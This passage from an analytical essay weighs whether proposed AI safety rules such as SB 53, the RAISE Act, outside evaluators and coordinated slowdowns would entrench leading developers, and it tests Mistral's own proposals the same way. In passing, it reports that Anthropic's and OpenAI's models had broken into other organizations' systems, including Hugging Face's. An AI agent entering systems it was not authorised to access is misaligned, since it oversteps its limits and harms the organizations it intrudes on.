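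Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a licence. The FINRA-style body would come closer to licensing because it would test models before wide release. Companies could have representatives on the board supervising tests of their competitors' models. Meta and Mistral both have reason to distrust such a board, particularly if Google, whose scientist proposed it, had a seat.

A Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire outside evaluators every four months divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. At The Future Society's rate for the largest models, three evaluations a year would cost about €1.2 million. That is too little to drive out a large developer, and the proposal doesn't cover small ones.

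### Who would gain from slowing down

A limit on speed is harder to judge than a fee for tests. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is possible among companies that slow down together, since none of them gains on the others. The effect on a company behind them, such as Mistral, is less clear.

Suppose Mistral is nine months behind the leaders, who then halve their pace for a year while Mistral continues at full speed. The leaders make six months' worth of progress and Mistral makes twelve, so their lead shrinks to three months.

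If the limit also applied to Mistral, the company would need 18 months instead of nine to reach the leaders' current level. The companies' ranking would stay the same, and the leaders would have twice as long to sell their better models before Mistral matched them. The charge of entrenchment would then be right about the effect, whatever Amodei intended. His plan refers to leading companies in democratic countries, which may or may not include Mistral.

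Embedded evaluators have a smaller effect. A team of five at a hypothetical €300,000 each would cost €1.5 million a year, which is trivial for Anthropic but would raise the €20 million start-up's costs by 7.5%. A revenue threshold would solve this. A developer might also worry about outsiders learning its training methods, and a small company with one valuable idea has more to lose from a leak than a large one with many.

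### The accused companies' reply, and Mistral's own interests

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture for doing so. In November he added that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices. Some of the evidence supports him, though it is convenient for a company to believe that the world is safer when it leads. A company that only wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have waited for a law, but Anthropic promised access to evaluators before anyone else had agreed to do the same, and OpenAI stopped its largest training runs while its competitors could continue.

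The two companies also had reason to take these steps to reassure customers and governments, because both had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. They therefore weren't only trying to burden competitors, but they may still have been acting in their own interests.

They also don't seem to have captured their regulator. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, and Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two safety bills. His administration was investigating Anthropic, while Zuckerberg, who wanted less regulation, could make his case to the president directly. If any companies had captured American AI policy in 2026, they were more likely the ones that wanted fewer rules.

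The same test applies to Mistral's own proposals. Mistral sells computing power in Europe, so its proposed rule on certified European data centres would cost it little and could bring in customers, while American competitors might have to move their work. The rule is much closer to the third row of the table than SB 53 is. Mistral's charge against the Americans also helps it sell to European governments that already want a local supplier.

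None of this shows whether any of the rules is good. The economist Bruce Yandle wrote in 1983 that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had the support of both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally while the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits didn't show whether drinking did harm. Mistral may be right that the American developers would gain from some safety rules, but the dangers may still be real. European data centres may also be more secure against foreign pressure, even though Mistral would profit from them.

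Lawmakers can check some of the factual claims without trusting either side. Hugging Face can confirm what OpenAI's agents did to its systems, and evaluators can test whether a new model could do something worse. Knowing who gains from a rule is more useful when lawmakers are writing it. If they fear that a licence would protect the leading companies, they can give the regulator 30 days to object, keep competitors off its board and exempt companies below a certain revenue.
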